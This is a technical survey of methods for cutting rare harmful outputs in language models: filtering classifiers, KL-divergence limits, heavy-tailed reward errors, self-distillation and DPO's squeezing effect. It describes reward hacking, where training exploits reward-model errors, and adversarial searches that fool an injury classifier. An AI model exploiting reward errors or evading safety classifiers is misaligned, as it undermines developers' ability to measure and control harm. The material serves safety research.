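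They tested the filter on about 100,000 new examples. About 2.4% of completions contained an injury without the filter, compared with an estimated 0.003% with it (95% interval 0 to 0.007%). The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious completions and rejected 25.5% of harmless ones. Putting those two error rates into the filter rule gives $R \approx 910$ and a final rate of 0.00275%, close to their estimate. In the normal-score example, the same error rates correspond to a $d$ of about 3.8.

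Rejecting so much harmless text did little visible damage to quality. Contractors preferred filtered completions to unfiltered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. During development, Ziegler and colleagues had used thresholds that put the filtered generator 0.5 nats from the unfiltered one, because an early check found no significant loss of quality at that distance. A perfect filter would have needed only 0.024 nats, about a twentieth as much. The classifiers rejected about 30% of randomly chosen completions but 50–60% of those drawn while the system was running, because some story openings needed many attempts. For 4 of 5,000 openings, all 100 attempts failed.

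Ziegler and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool the classifier and the developers retrain it on them. Contractors wrote examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those, and the contractors then used a tool that suggested word substitutions to lower the classifier's score. After this training, contractors took twice as long to fool the classifier. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change, with each of the four classifiers missing two or three injuries.

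All four classifiers missed one of those examples, a remark about "remembering your past life", which implies that somebody once died. This could be a blind spot or a borderline case, and there are too few examples to tell which. The labellers disagreed with each other on 0.39% of the test examples, over a hundred times the failure rate they were helping to measure.

A few months later, Ziegler reviewed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted under the username dmz. The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury. Ziegler admitted that they "fell well short of that target" and that their first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a colleague had produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by irrelevant talk of patrol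 boats. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, below the threshold.

dmz blamed several choices. The classifier was too small to learn much from the adversarial examples, and most of those were borderline cases, because contractors had been told to get the score as low as they could. The team had also retrained only once while collecting examples with the tool. Much of the apparent gain in robustness, dmz suspected, came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

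In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also missed the exploding eyes when asked directly, but caught them when asked to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, who had found the example, replied that he wasn't surprised a different model caught it, because the attack was built against this particular classifier. A second scorer may well catch what the first one misses, but someone who searches for outputs that fool the second may find new ones.

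### When the errors have heavy tails

Thomas found the exploding eyes by searching for low injury scores. Reinforcement learning similarly searches for high rewards, and it can find errors that almost never occur in ordinary samples. Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic Goodhart theorem describes the extreme case, in which average reward can grow without limit with almost no KL divergence. The theorem is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

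Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of an output's true quality and an error. They illustrate the theorem with a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which most scores lie within a few points of zero but huge ones occasionally occur. Suppose the new model raises the combined probability of all outputs scoring above $t$ to $1/t^{0.8}$, and otherwise behaves as before:

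| Threshold $t$ | Probability of a higher score, before | Probability of a higher score, after | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1 in 900 million | 0.4% | 6 | 0.056 nats |
| One million | 1 in $9 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 nats |
| One billion | 1 in $9 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.000006% | 95 | 0.000003 nats |

The gain rises while the KL divergence falls towards zero. If the rewards were normally distributed with the same spread, a gain of 24 would require a KL divergence of at least 96 nats.

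If true quality is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the reference model must have almost the same average quality, so nearly all of the gain in reward is error. The theorem therefore applies only when errors are heavy-tailed, quality is light-tailed and the reward has no effective upper limit. It proves only that such models exist. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence, possibly improving true quality. They are more worried about training that holds KL to a fixed limit, because making the rare errors more extreme can then raise the reward without increasing the divergence.

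Selecting outputs by a very high threshold on the reward has the same weakness. If the reward's errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. A filter that removes only the worst-scoring outputs is much safer. If it keeps 80% of outputs, it can't make any output more than 1.25 times as likely, so it can't make a rare error common.

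Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. This can fail without independence, as in their example of a scorer that is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but makes large random errors on middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go to middling outputs that happen to be overrated, and as selection becomes stricter, average quality eventually falls back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have seen quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

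Their evidence on the tails of real reward models came partly from ordinary sampling. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter model, Starling, looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model but were harder to interpret for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Ordinary samples are weak evidence of what a determined search would find, and there were far too many possible strings to check them all.

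*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports a more adversarial test, in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to raise the score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model with any sequence of tokens, sensible or not. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score used in training kept rising, while the score from a second reward model, not used in training, rose and then fell. With a Rényi penalty instead, both scores rose and levelled off. The set-up was artificial, since the first reward model never saw the prompt and the second scorer was itself only a reward model. Still, the results suggest that a reward model's scores can look light-tailed on ordinary text and become heavy-tailed under attack.

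Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents unlimited gains, but Kwa and colleagues caution that it can cause errors where large values are real. In stock trading, for example, an agent with clipped rewards would ignore huge losses. That seems less of a concern for a harm score, since the judge's verdict is already yes or no. Even within a fixed range, the top scores can be inaccurate. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, study rewards between 0 and 1, and use "heavy-tailed" differently, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. They show that always picking the highest-scoring response is then risky, because scores near the top are often too high, and they adjust how strongly to favour high scores for each prompt. Another approach is to keep training in regions where the reward is reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning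 from Human Feedback* (2026) does this by favouring solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the objective, and reports better results than with a KL penalty.

There is good reason to doubt the most extreme cases of catastrophic Goodhart, at least with current methods. Training by sampling can only reinforce outputs it has drawn, and in the Student $t$ example, the reference model would need about $9 \times 10^{17}$ draws to produce one with a reward of a million. Ordinary training would almost certainly never draw such an output, and if it did, the reward would stand out in any log among scores near zero. The case for doubt is weaker if a model can work out which outputs the reward function scores highly and produce them directly, or if developers inspect only a few outputs after training, when one response in 60,000 is exploiting the error. An alarm for extreme rewards would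 also miss blind spots such as the exploding eyes example, which scored 0.10%, much like a harmless sentence.

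## How close do current training methods come to the smallest change?

Most training aims for a high average reward, not a particular harmful-output rate, so a fair way to judge a method is to compare its average reward with the highest that any model could reach at the same KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived this limit in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* and measured how far common methods fall short of it.

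### The most reward for a given change

The best possible model under a KL penalty is the exponential tilt, which satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{tilt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \ln Z.$$

Averaged over the tilted model's responses, the left-hand side is KL(new, reference). Averaged over the reference model's responses, it is minus KL(reference, new). Subtracting one average from the other removes $\ln Z$ and leaves

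$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_{\text{new}})\big].$$

The best gain in reward is therefore the KL coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Earlier work gave only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and assumed light-tailed rewards.

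A reward of −1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others gives a simple check of the identity. Training with this reward divides the odds of harm by $R = e^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 1/\ln R$. The KL divergences in the two directions add up to $(p-q)\ln R$, and multiplying this sum by $\beta$ gives $p - q$, which is both the gain in reward and the drop in the harmful-output rate. For a cut from 0.1% to one in a million, $\beta$ is 0.145, the two divergences add up to 0.0069 nats, and the gain is 0.000999.

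Researchers can estimate how much the tilted model would improve the average reward without training it. They draw responses from the reference model, weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, and subtract the unweighted average reward from the weighted average. They can use the same weights to estimate the KL divergence, and repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ traces the whole limit curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about a thousand samples per prompt were enough for most of the curve.

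The estimate is least reliable when the KL divergence is large. When $\beta$ is very small, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring sample, and the divergence estimated from $n$ samples cannot exceed $\ln n$. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 9.21 nats, even if the model's true divergence could be much larger.

### A test on harmful requests

For their safety experiment, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. They trained a reward model on safety comparisons and drew 10,000 responses to each prompt to estimate the limit. They compared this limit with best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, and with three training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO. PPO and GRPO are widely used forms of reinforcement learning, and GRPO scores each response relative to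 others for the same prompt. The researchers tried 13 settings each for PPO and GRPO and 18 for DPO, and repeated the comparison on a smaller model that summarises Reddit posts.

| | Highest reward gain, safety | Share of the limit | Highest reward gain, summaries | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
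| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.187 | 48% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

These are the highest gains at any KL divergence up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summaries. The PPO figure for summaries excludes two higher-scoring runs that were too noisy to trust. At every KL divergence tested, best-of-N was on or near the limit and the trained models were well below it. Gains also depended a good deal on settings. On the safety task, the worst PPO run gained only 0.918 and the worst DPO run only 0.512.

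At the highest divergences, best-of-N matches the limit partly by construction, because the estimated limit there is little more than the best of 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-N picks when N is 10,000. The match at lower divergences is more informative. Best-of-N also has an advantage over the trained models because it uses the reward model to score responses to every test prompt, whereas a trained model must rely on what it learned about which responses score well. DPO has no access to the reward model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that drawing too few responses per prompt or scaling rewards badly may also hurt the training methods, but they leave the explanation open.

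None of these figures measures how often a model produces harmful outputs. Suppose a harmful response scores 10 points below a typical one. If the model gives such a response once in a thousand times, its average reward falls by 0.01, less than half a percent of the gain in the table. A method could therefore come very close to the limit on average reward and still produce harmful responses a thousand times as often as a target of one in a million allows.

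The range of divergences is also far wider than removing harm usually requires. With a perfect judge, a model must change by 2.30 nats to stop giving harmful responses to a prompt that produces them 90% of the time. Beyond that point, the model gains reward mostly by replacing acceptable responses with others that the reward model scores higher.

### The price of best-of-N

If no two responses have the same reward, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model depends only on N:

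$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

If a share $v$ of the reference model's probability is on responses with lower reward than a given response, picking the best of N makes that response $N v^{N-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the formula. The divergence is 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.2 for N = 10,000.

The system must generate and score N responses to answer a single request, and each extra nat of change multiplies N by about 2.7, so large changes take a lot of compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call N = 10,000 impractical for a deployed product.

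The formula overstates the change when the same response or the same score can come up more than once. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter bound that uses the probability of each response. For example, if the reference model has only two responses, each with probability one half, best-of-10 is 0.69 nats away from it, but the formula gives 1.40.

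With a perfect yes/no judge of harm and ties broken at random, best-of-N returns a harmful response only when all N draws are harmful, which happens with probability $p^N$. At a starting rate of 0.1%, two draws are enough to reach one in a million. The relative probabilities of harmless responses stay the same, so the change is the smallest possible, 0.00099 nats. If a reward model instead gave every response a slightly different score, best-of-2 would produce a change of 0.19 nats, nearly 200 times as much, because it would also select among harmless responses. Much of the change in a reward-trained model may come from this kind of selection, which is unrelated to harm.

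### When the reward is wrong

The limit assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a model tilted toward the true reward with one tilted toward an imperfect reward. The second model's probability for each response is the first's multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, where the error is the imperfect reward minus the true one. If a harmful response scores 0.5 too high and $\beta$ is 0.1, $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ is about 148. Halving $\beta$ to allow a larger change squares this, to about 22,000.

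The weight on overrated responses grows exponentially with the error divided by the KL coefficient. They describe the resulting loss of true reward as growing the same way, but it must level off if the true reward has a fixed range. They also prove an upper limit on the loss, proportional to the typical size of the errors on the reference model's own responses. But for rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier in that limit can be almost five billion, so it guarantees little for a reward model that is accurate only on ordinary samples. They did not test this part of the theory in experiments.

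Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and average to zero. The loss then shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of models. As with a second filter, averaging doesn't help with errors that the models share.

A reward model that makes the same error in scoring every refusal could matter a lot for safety. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of responses. If people compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers, the data contain no information about how the two groups compare. The reward model could add the same amount, however large, to the score of every refusal and still fit every comparison perfectly. The policy trained on it might then refuse almost everything or almost nothing.

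### Training on the model's own safe answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of safe responses, which developers often get from a larger model, the teacher. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *THINKSAFE* that the model being trained, the student, can often supply better ones. Their method samples the student's ordinary responses to harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, it first adds a note that the prompt is harmful and an instruction to refuse. A safety classifier discards responses it judges unsafe, and the student then trains on the rest without the added text.

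For harmless prompts, this training target is the filtered distribution, and so the smallest possible change. The refusal instruction complicates matters for harmful prompts, because it can favour some safe responses over others. If $h$ is the share of harmful prompts, the theorem compares the average divergence of the two training targets from the original student:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{teacher}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{own}} = (1-h)\,G_{\text{harmless}} + h\,(G_{\text{harmful}} - H).$$

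Each $G$ is the divergence of the teacher's accepted responses from the student's accepted responses on that type of prompt, and $H$ is the divergence that the refusal instruction introduces. Training on the student's own answers involves a smaller change only if the right-hand side is positive.

An instruction that makes every safe response ten times as likely gives $H = 0$, because their relative probabilities don't change. If it makes half of them (by probability) ten times as likely and leaves the other half unchanged, $H$ is 0.39 nats. The theorem also gives an upper bound on $H$ based on how unevenly the instruction acts. In this example, the bound is 0.51 nats. A teacher whose answers closely resemble the student's could still do better. The formula doesn't depend on the teacher's size.

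Lee and colleagues did not measure these divergences. Their closest evidence is perplexity, which is higher when the original student assigns lower probability to each token of the training text. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open reasoning model, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1, a set of safety examples written with a larger teacher. The difference in log perplexity is about 1.6 nats per token, but it can't all be read as KL divergence, because perplexity also rises when the source's writing is more varied.

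The results on behaviour mostly favour ThinkSafe. It cut the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 38.2% to 9.6%, and raised its average accuracy on maths and science problems from 74.5% to 77.2%. When Lee and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers from a similarly sized model of another family, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points. But three of the teacher-based methods slightly beat ThinkSafe on reasoning with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the largest they tested, so distance from the teacher does not fully explain the differences in reasoning accuracy.

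They also compared ThinkSafe with methods that learn from the student's current responses throughout training. The safety score here averages the harmful-response rates on three tests and the rate of over-refusal on a fourth, so lower is better:

| Method, on Qwen3-0.6B | Safety score | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
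| Token-by-token self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

In the self-distillation row, the teacher is the student model itself, given the refusal instruction, and the student learns to match it without that instruction. Adding a KL term to ThinkSafe improved both safety and reasoning, which suggests that a safer model need not change more on harmless prompts.

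The same classifier, Llama-Guard-3, was used to filter the training data and to identify harmful responses in the tests, so harms it misses would go undetected in both. The remaining rates are also far above a one-in-a-million target. On HarmBench, the 4-billion-parameter model's odds of a harmful response fell only about sixfold.

To see how much the refusal instruction mattered, Lee and colleagues removed it, sampled five responses to each prompt, and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that gets safe responses half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so most of the training prompts were ones the model already handled well. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the safety score (lower is better) rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after this training, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe.

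### Does a larger change do more damage?

A small enough KL divergence rules out large side effects on the prompts where it is measured. For any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy or a judge's rating of flattery, the average can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this inequality to bound how much a model can lose on an earlier task. A divergence of 0.001 nats allows a change of at most 2.2 percentage points. At 2 nats the inequality allows any change, and a long response can reach 2 nats because tiny shifts at each token add up. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger divergences do harm.

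The best-known evidence concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with GRPO lost much less performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and coding.

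To find out why, they built a toy version that they could train many times. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many perfect solutions, some much closer to the original network than others. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing. KL(reference, new), measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. KL(new, reference) accounted for 93% and total variation distance for 80%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%.

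They then calculated the perfect solution with the smallest divergence and taught it to the network with supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experiment changed the distance while keeping the training method the same. The link was weaker in the language models, where KL accounted for 71% of the variation.

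Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current responses. For a yes/no reward, they prove that an idealised version converges to the closest model that always succeeds, even without a KL penalty. If the model can represent the filtered distribution, it converges to that distribution. The proof requires that any blend of two possible models is also possible, which isn't generally true of neural networks. The shortfall of PPO and GRPO on Zephyr suggests that practical training can end up far from this ideal.

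The shape of the starting distribution may matter too. In a simplified setting with bell curves, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the original distribution has a single peak. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting when the distribution had several peaks, which they think is closer to a language model.

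A later test gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports the correlation between KL on the training data and declines in maths and instruction-following, for two models that learned new facts. For synthetic news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so any value between about −0.8 and 0.8 could easily be chance. The experiment therefore neither refutes the link nor gives it real support.

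The same experiments show that a KL penalty can do little to protect existing abilities when the training data push the model strongly towards different outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles cut one model's maths score from 50% to 24%. With a fairly strong KL penalty, the score fell to 28% instead. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, kept the score at 44%, but the model learned somewhat fewer of the new facts.

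*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) challenges the explanation based on on-policy training. It tested a form of self-distillation in which a better-informed copy of the model corrects every token of the model's own responses. Although this method is on-policy, it moved the model further than GRPO did and caused more forgetting. After training on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, the self-distilled model scored 34% on maths, down from a peak of 56%, and 10% on tool use, down from 49% before any training. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category. The results fit the claim that larger shifts go with more forgetting, but they show that learning from a model's own responses doesn't guarantee a small shift.

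The damage also depended on which tasks Wang and colleagues tested. Self-distillation on one subject usually helped with very similar tasks and often left very different ones unharmed or improved. The largest losses were on tasks in between, which were similar enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. A single KL figure, measured on the training prompts, can't show which tasks those are.

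## Why is a probability that is already small hard to lower further?

In theory, cutting a model's harmful outputs from one in a thousand to one in a million requires very little change, less than 0.001 nats. But training works through many small steps, and in ordinary training these steps have less effect on a harmful output as it gets rarer. A developer can make training act more strongly on rare outputs, but this tends to disturb everything else the model might write.

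### The shortage of samples

In reinforcement learning, training directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the model generates it. If that probability is one in a million, the model generates the response about once per million samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that a response can also become less likely indirectly, if training makes other responses more likely or similar ones less likely.

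A small calculation shows how quickly the push weakens. A language model gives each option a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let one output, with probability $p$, have a reward of $-c$ and all others a reward of 0. Without a KL penalty, the average reinforcement learning step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by

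$$\Delta z_{\text{harmful}} = -\eta c\,p\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta c\,p\,\pi_j \text{ for every other output } j.$$

Both changes are proportional to $p$, so the harmful probability falls at a speed proportional to $p^2$. After $t$ small steps it is roughly

$$p(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + at},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability and $a$ lies between $\eta c$ and $2\eta c$. Going from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand takes $9{,}000/a$ steps, the next tenfold cut takes $90{,}000/a$, and the one after that takes $900{,}000/a$. Real training can do better, because optimisers rescale their steps and models generalise from one output to another.

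Supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples has the same weakness. If an output never appears in the data, training pushes its logit down in proportion to its current probability. Raising the penalty $c$ strengthens the push in reinforcement learning, but only on samples that the model draws.

### A second model that looks for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the outputs that the first one should avoid. The second model aims at the distribution

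$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)},$$

which is the main model's current distribution, tilted towards low reward. A larger $\kappa$ concentrates it on the worst outputs. Because $\sigma$ depends on the main model's current probabilities, the search moves on as training suppresses each kind of bad output.

The main model then trains on two sets of samples, its own and the second model's. Training raises

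$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}[\ln \pi(y \mid x)],$$

treating $\sigma$ as fixed during each step. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lowers the log probability of the bad outputs, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. The second model matches $\sigma$ only approximately, so the method gives more weight to samples that the second model draws too rarely. Zhao and colleagues train it with KL($\sigma$, second model), the direction that heavily penalises missing a kind of bad output altogether.

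An earlier version of the second term failed. It applied reinforcement learning to the bad samples, comparing each one's reward with their average. Since nearly all the samples were bad, training raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the main model soon learned to write them.

To test the basic idea, Zhao and colleagues had DistilGPT2, a very small model, complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. They counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. With only two tokens, they could calculate the exact rate of bad outputs by running the model once for each of roughly 50,000 possible first tokens. Standard reinforcement learning cut the rate quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower rate, with almost the same average reward.

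Without a KL penalty, the model typically ended up writing "member member" or "contributor contributor", a problem that the average reward didn't show. With a strong penalty, it again produced outputs such as "world leader" and "college professor". RePULSe still had a lower bad-output rate than reinforcement learning with extra penalties for low reward, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

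The larger experiments used about 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to draw out harmful responses:

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward below which an output counts as bad | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test samples per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds low enough that most outputs below them were egregious, so they missed some milder harms. They then varied the training settings and plotted average return against the bad-output rate. RePULSe achieved better trade-offs between the two than the alternatives, although for SmolLM the advantage appeared only at the lower bad-output rates. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically optimised prompt endings, but that test used only ten prompts.

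With a KL penalty, the model with the highest possible return still has some bad outputs, so any model with fewer must have a lower return. But the unavoidable loss is tiny. If a fraction $q$ of the best model's outputs are bad, filtering them out lowers its return by $-\beta\ln(1-q)$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With $\beta = 2$ and $q = 0.3\%$, the loss is 0.006, on a scale where rewards usually run from −10 to 10. Any larger loss comes from the training method.

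RePULSe needs two sets of samples for each update, which roughly doubles the computation. The main comparison gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model, yet it still performed better. It could do so with fewer updates because the models were nearly fully trained. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that made twice as many updates.

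These experiments don't show that RePULSe can reach one in a million. The bad-output rates were probably on the order of 0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama, because Zhao and colleagues also reported average rewards for those worst fractions of outputs and chose the percentages to roughly match the thresholds. The second model starts as a copy of the main one, so if the main model is already very safe, the copy may also produce too few bad outputs to learn from. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem for larger and better-trained models. A capable second model would also be dangerous if it leaked, since its training makes it produce harmful text.

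### Where the removed probability goes

RePULSe's second term acts on the logarithm of a bad output's probability, so the push on a sample does not fade as the output becomes rare. For an output $k$, the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi_k}{\partial z_k} = 1 - \pi_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln \pi_k}{\partial z_j} = -\pi_j \text{ for } j \neq k.$$

A step of size $\eta$ against output $k$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1-\pi_k)$, which is close to $\eta$ for a rare output. It also raises the logit of every other output $j$ by $\eta\pi_j$, which multiplies that output's probability by $e^{\eta\pi_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

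$Z$ is a weighted average of $e^{\Delta z}$ over all outputs, so the output whose logit increases most must gain probability. This is the most likely output other than $k$. Less likely outputs usually lose probability, even though training doesn't target them. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and proved it for simple softmax classifiers.

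Take four possible outputs with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, where the last is harmful. One step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.7, +0.2, +0.099 and −0.999. Repeating the step gives:

| Steps | Likeliest | Second | Third | Harmful | KL divergence from the start | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.799 | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.0002 | 0.026 nats | 0.0005 nats |
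| 2 | 0.888 | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.00004 | 0.10 nats | 0.0008 nats |
| 4 | 0.978 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.0000009 | 0.27 nats | 0.0010 nats |

The first step cuts the probability of the harmful output about fivefold, but it also raises that of the most likely output by ten percentage points, and the KL divergence is more than fifty times the minimum. After four steps, the harmful rate is below one in a million and the model gives the same answer 98% of the time. Training would have had to raise the three harmless logits equally to match the filtered distribution.

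Pushing against a common output has the opposite effect. In the same example, one step against the likeliest output lowers its probability from 0.7 to 0.594 and raises the other three. Squeezing is worst when the model strongly favours one output and the rejected output is already unlikely, which is usually the case for a rare harmful output.

The average reinforcement learning step has the same direction as this direct push but is scaled down by the harmful output's probability, so it also causes squeezing, but slowly. A KL penalty counteracts this. If all harmless outputs have the same reward, the optimum under the penalty preserves their relative probabilities, so training that reached that optimum would undo the squeezing. The large distortion in the example comes from the path training takes and from stopping before the optimum.

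### Squeezing in real language models

DPO has a weaker safeguard because its loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. Training can lower the loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

To see where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrased versions of them, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Nearly all of these fell during DPO. But the log probability of the most likely token at each position along the preferred response, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

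When training concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, those tokens may not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training. It may also explain why DPO tends to work better on the model's own responses. Text from people or other models is often unlikely under the model being trained, and lowering the probability of unlikely text causes more concentration.

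That remedy only partly works for rare harms. Squeezing happens at each token, and a harmful response can be rare because of one unlikely token, such as the first word of an agreement to help. Training against that token pushes down a probability that is already small, even if the model wrote the response itself.

Real models are also more complicated than the four-output example. Training changes weights that many prompts and responses share, so lowering the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Ren and Sutherland's formula for the change in each prediction includes a separate term for this similarity. They assume this term stays fairly stable during training, and they checked this in their experiments. The proof for simple classifiers does not establish how strong the squeezing effect will be in a large model.

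### Do the repairs work?

Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive fix was to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses would no longer be so unlikely when DPO pushed their probability down. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model beat the usual one in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This approach is reasonable for ordinary preference data, where the rejected response is often decent, but using it on dangerous outputs would require a developer to first teach the model to produce them.

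Another approach is to stop pushing once a response is unlikely enough. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's term in the loss by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate stays close to 1 while the model gives the response's tokens reasonable probabilities and shrinks when those probabilities become very low. They also tested two older variants of DPO that discourage the gap between responses from growing without limit, IPO and Cal-DPO. For Pythia-410M, log probabilities changed as follows:

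| Method | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| DPO with a gate based on the whole response | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

Plain DPO lowered the log probability of unrelated responses slightly more than that of the rejected ones. The gate removed most of this side effect, but Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate. Both methods also lowered the rejected responses much less than plain DPO did. A fall of 26.35 in log probability divides the probability by about 280 billion, while a fall of 7.31 divides it by about 1,500. These figures describe particular responses in the data, so they don't measure a change in the rate of harmful outputs.

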